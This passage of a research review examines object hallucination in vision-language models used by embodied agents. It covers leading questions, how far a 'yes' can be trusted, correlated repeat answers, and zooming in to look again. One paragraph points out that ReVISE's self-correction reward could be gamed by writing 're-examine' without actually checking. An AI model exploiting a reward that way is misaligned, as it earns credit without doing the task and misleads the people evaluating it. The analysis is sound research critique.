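The HalluScope and PVFH-Bench results showed that VLMs accept absent objects more readily when a question assumes they are present ("What is the egg resting on?") than when it is neutral ("Do you see an egg?"). In PVFH-Bench, asking the neutral question first would have caught most of the errors on look-alikes.

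PRISM's questions must begin with "Do you see", but they can still assume that an object is there. In one printed example, the agent has to walk down a flight of stairs. The language model generates a question about whether there is a staircase, then another about whether there is a handrail "along the staircase". Because it generates all its questions at once, it can't drop the second if the answer to the first is no. For another view in the same example, it uses the phrase "the potential staircase", which is safer.

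The two printed examples with contradictory answers about a staircase also happen to differ in how they ask about a landing. In one, the question is "Is there a landing area visible?", and the VLM answers no. In the other, the language model asks about a landing "while looking at the downward staircase", and the VLM answers yes. This difference would be expected if the wording misled the VLM. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the staircase question was worded the same way in both examples and still got contradictory answers.

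An assumption in a question can cause an error even when the VLM doesn't invent the object. In the CD example, one question was whether there was "a way to access or move CDs to the dining table". The VLM answered that there was no visible pathway to the table, and the merged description included this as a fact about the room. Another question was whether there was a dining table "separate from the one with the laptop", which assumes that the table in view is not the dining table. The VLM answered no, and the description then stated that there was no separate dining table. If the table with the laptop was the right one, the loop had obscured the agent's destination.

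A simple remedy would be to ask about details only after a "yes" to the neutral question. Aissi and colleagues did not test a version of PRISM that does this.

### How far to trust a "yes"

The value of an answer also depends on how plausible the object is and how often it is in view. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of any agent. Suppose an object is in 10% of an agent's views, and the VLM answers as accurately as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did for Khayatan and colleagues. With $\pi$ for the share of views that contain the object, $h$ for the share of present objects that get a "yes" and $f$ for the share of absent objects that do, the chance that a "yes" is right is

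$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

Out of 1,000 views, 100 contain the object, and the VLM answers "yes" for 94 of them. If the object is as easy to rule out as HalluScope's random ones ($f$ = 2.8%), the VLM also answers "yes" for about 25 of the other 900 views, so a "yes" is right 79% of the time. If the object is plausible ($f$ = 18.5%), the VLM wrongly answers "yes" for about 167 of those views, and a "yes" is right only 36% of the time. Most objects in a household task are plausible ones.

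A "no" is much more reliable than a "yes". Even when the object is plausible, only 6 of about 740 "no" answers are wrong. A question that assumes the object is present leads to more errors, because the VLM would then accept the object in 35.2% of the views without it, or about 317 of 900. Even if the VLM also accepted the object in all 100 views that contain it, only 24% of the acceptances would be right.

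In ALFWorld, 91% of the "yes" answers from the VLM in PRISM were right, far more than 36%. With HalluScope's false-alarm rate for plausible objects, the VLM could have reached 91% only if the objects were in view for about two thirds of the questions. Either the objects were often in view, or the VLM made fewer false alarms in these simulated rooms than it would with HalluScope's carefully chosen objects.

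### Asking twice

Asking again helps check an unreliable "yes" only if the new answer can differ from the first. In the illustration, if errors were independent across answers, a second "yes" would raise the chance that a plausible object is there from 36% to 74%, and a third to 94%. If later answers always matched the first, the chance would stay at 36% however often the agent asked.

Real answers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that in a share $c$ of cases the second answer just repeats the first, and that otherwise it is independent. Each further "yes" then multiplies the odds that the object is present by

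$$\frac{c + (1-c)\,h}{c + (1-c)\,f}$$

The factor is about 5 when $c$ is 0 but only 1.6 when $c$ is a half, in which case the second "yes" raises the chance from 36% to 48%.

Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, measured such repetition on a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot. The robot looked for a blue office chair, a red stool, an orange traffic cone and a person. The system accepted a detection only if its VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported high confidence and direct visual evidence. Across 256 images, the VLM never reported a target that wasn't visible, but it missed 21 of the 63 that were. It missed the chair in 10 of 15 images but found the cone in all 16. Even in clear views, it missed 29% of targets.

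The researchers then chose eight viewpoints from which a target was visible and had the robot leave and return to each one six times. In 36 of 40 cases, a visit had the same outcome as the one before. If the outcomes had been independent, about 20 would have matched. The robot missed the target on 87% of visits that came after a miss, compared with 6% of visits that came after a detection.

In the formula, that gap suggests a value of $c$ of about 0.8. If false alarms were equally repetitive, a second "yes" in the illustration would raise the chance only from 36% to 40%. That assumption is a guess, because the robot made no false alarms in these tests. The study also can't separate true repetition from some objects being hard to detect from some places, but the effect is the same for an agent that doesn't know which places those are.

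The researchers then removed the objects and repeated the visits. From the three viewpoints for the chair, the robot recorded six misses in a row both when the chair was there and when it was gone, so the misses gave no information about whether it was there. If the misses had been independent, at the chair's overall miss rate of two thirds, they would have lowered the chance that the chair was still there from an initial 50% to about 8%.

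PRISM's agent can recover from a wrong answer by looking again at a later step, but the robot's results suggest that this works only if the new view differs enough from the earlier one.

### Where a different answer can come from

A model that always picks its most probable next word gives the same answer to the same question about the same image every time. Asking again adds no information unless the question, the image or the model's way of picking words changes.

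Changing the wording has mixed results. In the robot study, a simple paraphrase changed no decisions on images where the target was visible. Asking for a broader category, such as "chair" instead of "blue office chair", recovered 11 of the 21 misses, but the system also accepted a different chair once. For the chair sequences that the robot kept getting wrong, rewording that preserved the object's identity corrected none of 18. Supplying an earlier photograph of the target didn't help either. The VLM accepted none of 12 comparisons when the target was present and none when it was absent.

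Hiding the first description from the VLM should make its answers more independent, but the effect was small in *CLOSE*, which measured how often the VLM gave a higher probability of "yes" for a real object than for an invented one. It did so 90% to 95% of the time without the caption, and including the caption in the question lowered this rate by 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. Li and Zhang found more harm when the description omitted a small object that the question was about, so withholding the description, as PRISM does, is sound.

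Asking a model to reconsider without giving it new information seems to work poorly. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that simply asking a model to "double-check" often fails because models justify their first answer. *ESC* (2026) describes a related "blind spot" in which models can correct errors presented to them but struggle to correct their own. Both papers base these statements on earlier research, not new measurements.

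Even a successful correction may not come from the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested models by starting their reasoning with a false statement. The models sometimes corrected themselves, but they often did so using general knowledge, for example that a kite is usually high in the sky and so unlikely to be lower than a volleyball. General knowledge happens to give the right answer about the kite, but when a model reports an absent microwave, general knowledge about kitchens caused the error.

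A second source with different weaknesses is more promising. Woodpecker's largest gains came from a separate object detector, and the planners that Chakraborty and colleagues corrected had a true list of objects. The second source can even be the same model's internal activity. In *CLOSE*, a simple classifier reads the activations when the VLM writes an object's name. It ranked 68% to 82% of the invented objects that the VLM confidently confirmed among the riskiest 35% of all mentions. Only 17% to 29% of the real objects that the VLM also confirmed fell in that group. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, combining the classifier with the question left 27 fewer invented objects and deleted 26 fewer real ones than the question alone.

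### Room for "no" and "unclear"

PRISM's VLM can answer "no" and can express doubt in its explanations, but the prompt for merging the answers tells the language model not to mention "the questions, the Q/A process, or uncertainty". Suppose the VLM answers that something behind the bowl may be an egg. The language model can state that there is an egg, which may be false, or leave it out, which may hide the one object the agent needs. Moving closer would be a sensible response to the doubt, but the policy never receives that information.

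Some evidence suggests that letting a model answer "don't know" helps. In ChatCaptioner, giving BLIP-2 this option removed far more bad answers than good ones. No version of PRISM keeps uncertainty in the final description, so we can only infer that an agent would benefit.

A "yes" answer also doesn't show how sure the model is. *CLOSE* instead uses the probability of "yes", and deletes the objects with the lowest values while the model writes the caption. The right cut-off varies greatly between models. Deleting 35% of mentions required a cut-off of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows results for this probability alone, and leaves out words that the scoring program wrongly counts as objects, such as the colour orange.

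| Model | Target share of mentions to delete | Invented objects remaining | Real objects lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 422 | 0 of 1,232 |
| | 20% | 204 | 76 |
| | 50% | 17 | 425 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 313 | 0 of 1,212 |
| | 20% | 84 | 58 |
| | 35% | 21 | 199 |

Mild deletion is worthwhile, particularly for Qwen3-VL, which lost 5% of its real objects and 73% of its invented ones. Removing nearly all of LLaVA-1.5's invented objects also removes a third of its real ones. Similarly, the robot's strict rule produced no false alarms but missed a third of the visible targets.

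Deleting an object once isn't always enough. After the object's name was banned, the models often mentioned it again under a synonym or a misspelling, so the researchers added a table to catch these. A loop that has a language model rewrite its answers needs a similar check, because rewriting can add objects, as the merge did in PRISM's CD example.

A "no" also needs careful wording, because "I don't see a chair" doesn't mean "there is no chair". Shrote and colleagues build this distinction into their robot. After a failed check, the robot stops treating the remembered location as a destination, but it keeps the memory and doesn't record the object as gone. In three test situations where the researchers had removed the stool, this version always chose somewhere else to search, while a version that forgot its failed checks always chose the old location.

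### Looking again

An agent can also re-examine the image, or move and take another one. *Dive into the Scene* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SceneDiver, a method for re-examining the same image. A separate model first converts the image into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their positions and relations such as "on" or "left of". The VLM uses the graph and the task to pick out regions that might matter, then zooms in on each one. If the expected object is there, the VLM keeps the region. If the view is unclear, it zooms in further, and if the object is missing, it searches nearby. Finally, a program dims and blurs everything outside the kept regions, and the VLM chooses an action.

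Unlike PRISM's VLM, this one has the task description throughout. If that leads it to report an egg that isn't there, the close-up is supposed to correct the error.

The researchers tested SceneDiver on a harder version of EmbodiedBench's navigation tasks, with small, distant or partly hidden targets. These are the success rates for plainly worded instructions:

| Model | Unaided | SceneDiver without zooming in | Full SceneDiver |
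|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7% | 37.3% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.3% | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 29.3% | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 59.3% | 63.3% | 66.0% |

Across these and three other kinds of instruction, the full method beat the unaided models in all 24 comparisons, by about 8 points on average. About half of that gain came from zooming in. More reasoning about the original image helped less, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on the plain instructions to 70.0%, compared with 74.7% for SceneDiver. In a simulated assembly task with 30 scenes, SceneDiver raised the success rate from 14.7% to 28.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 38.7% to 46.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

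Xiao and colleagues conclude that SceneDiver substantially reduces hallucination, but most of the gain probably comes from finding objects that the models had missed. In the harder navigation scenes, the unaided Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed objects in 47.8% of samples and reported nonexistent ones in 3.3%. Removing so few false objects can't explain much of an 11-point gain. The researchers give these error rates only for the unaided models.

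They do report hallucination and miss rates for SceneDiver, both below 2%, from a stress test in which they deleted 10% to 50% of the objects from the scene graph and checked whether zooming in would recover them. It did in 97% to 98% of cases. The recovery, hallucination and miss rates add up to 100% at each level of deletion, so they seem to describe what happened to the deleted objects, all of which were really there. The test shows that zooming in restores objects missing from the graph. To find out whether it also removes objects that don't exist, the researchers would have had to add some to the graph, such as a microwave in a kitchen that has none.

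Zooming in is limited to what the camera recorded, but a robot can move to get a new view. *I-Perceive* (2026) presents a model that chooses new viewpoints to suit a request in ordinary language. However, a new viewpoint may not correct the error. Shrote and colleagues tried a rule that counted only misses from viewpoints at least half a metre or 20 degrees apart. With this rule, the system correctly gave up on the object in all 48 sequences where they had removed it, but it also gave up in 18 of the 48 where the object was still there. All 18 involved the blue chair, which the VLM kept missing from different positions.

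### Training a model to check and revise

The loops so far use models that were not trained to correct themselves. In *Think, Look, and Revise*, Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to do so, under the name ReVISE. The models can call an object detector, zoom in, trace edges and estimate depth. In one example, the question is about a photo on a wall that shows a dark cave, but the detector picks out a different photo. The trained model identifies the mismatch and tries again with a more specific request.

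Training began with worked examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some confirm a correct result, some repeat a failed tool call with a better request, and some abandon the tool and rely on the image. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for correct answers, for accurate outlines around objects and for self-correction. These are the scores before and after the whole procedure:

| Test | 3B model, before | 3B model, after | 7B model, before | 7B model, after |
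|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench (counting) | 72.2 | 74.9 | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting and spatial relations) | 72.6 | 83.8 | 74.4 | 86.2 |
| BLINK-HARD (visual perception) | 41.7 | 63.9 | 50.0 | 64.0 |
| BLINK, selected tasks (visual perception) | 64.3 | 74.3 | 80.4 | 75.4 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 61.2 | 55.4 | 68.1 | 65.2 |

Much of the improvement in the larger model came from ordinary training. A version trained without the tools or the special rewards reached 86.9 on CountBench and 83.3 on CV-Bench. Both this version and the one trained with them did worse than the original model on the selected BLINK tasks.

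The self-correction reward made a clearer difference in a separate test, in which researchers trained the smaller model without it. With the reward, the model scored 7.1 points higher on the selected BLINK tasks, 5.3 higher on BLINK-HARD and 1.7 higher on CV-Bench, but only 0.5 higher on CountBench.

The reward is crude. The model gains a point if it writes "re-examine" and answers correctly, loses a point if it writes the word and answers wrongly, and gets nothing if it leaves the word out. If its chance of being right is $p$, writing the word earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, which is positive whenever $p$ is above one half. A model could therefore collect the reward by adding the word to any answer it was fairly sure of, without checking anything. The higher scores suggest that the training did more than teach the model to add the word, but how often a model writes "re-examine" would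 be poor evidence that it had looked again.

Some errors remained after training. Cheng and colleagues explain that cluttered or blurred parts of an image may not contain enough evidence to correct a tool's mistake, and that the step limit can cut the search short. Their tests measure counting and visual reasoning, so they don't show whether the trained models invent fewer objects.

### Conditions for a useful loop

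| The loop should help more if… | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| its questions don't assume the object is there | Neutral questions caused fewer false acceptances in tests on photographs | Asking for details only after a "yes" would help an agent |
| it asks about objects already in the description | Questions exposed about half of the invented objects in captions | The same would hold for goal-conditioned descriptions |
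| the object is often in view, or would look out of place | VLMs accept plausible absent objects more often than random ones | A "yes" about a rarely visible, plausible object needs further support |
| the second answer has different weaknesses from the first | A separate detector and a classifier of internal activity both helped; repeated visits by a robot mostly gave the same result | False alarms repeat as often as misses do |
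| the VLM can express doubt and the final description keeps it | A "don't know" option prevented more bad answers than good ones | The policy would act better if it knew about the doubt |
| it obtains new visual evidence | Zooming in raised success rates in navigation | Zooming in removes invented objects as well as finding missed ones |
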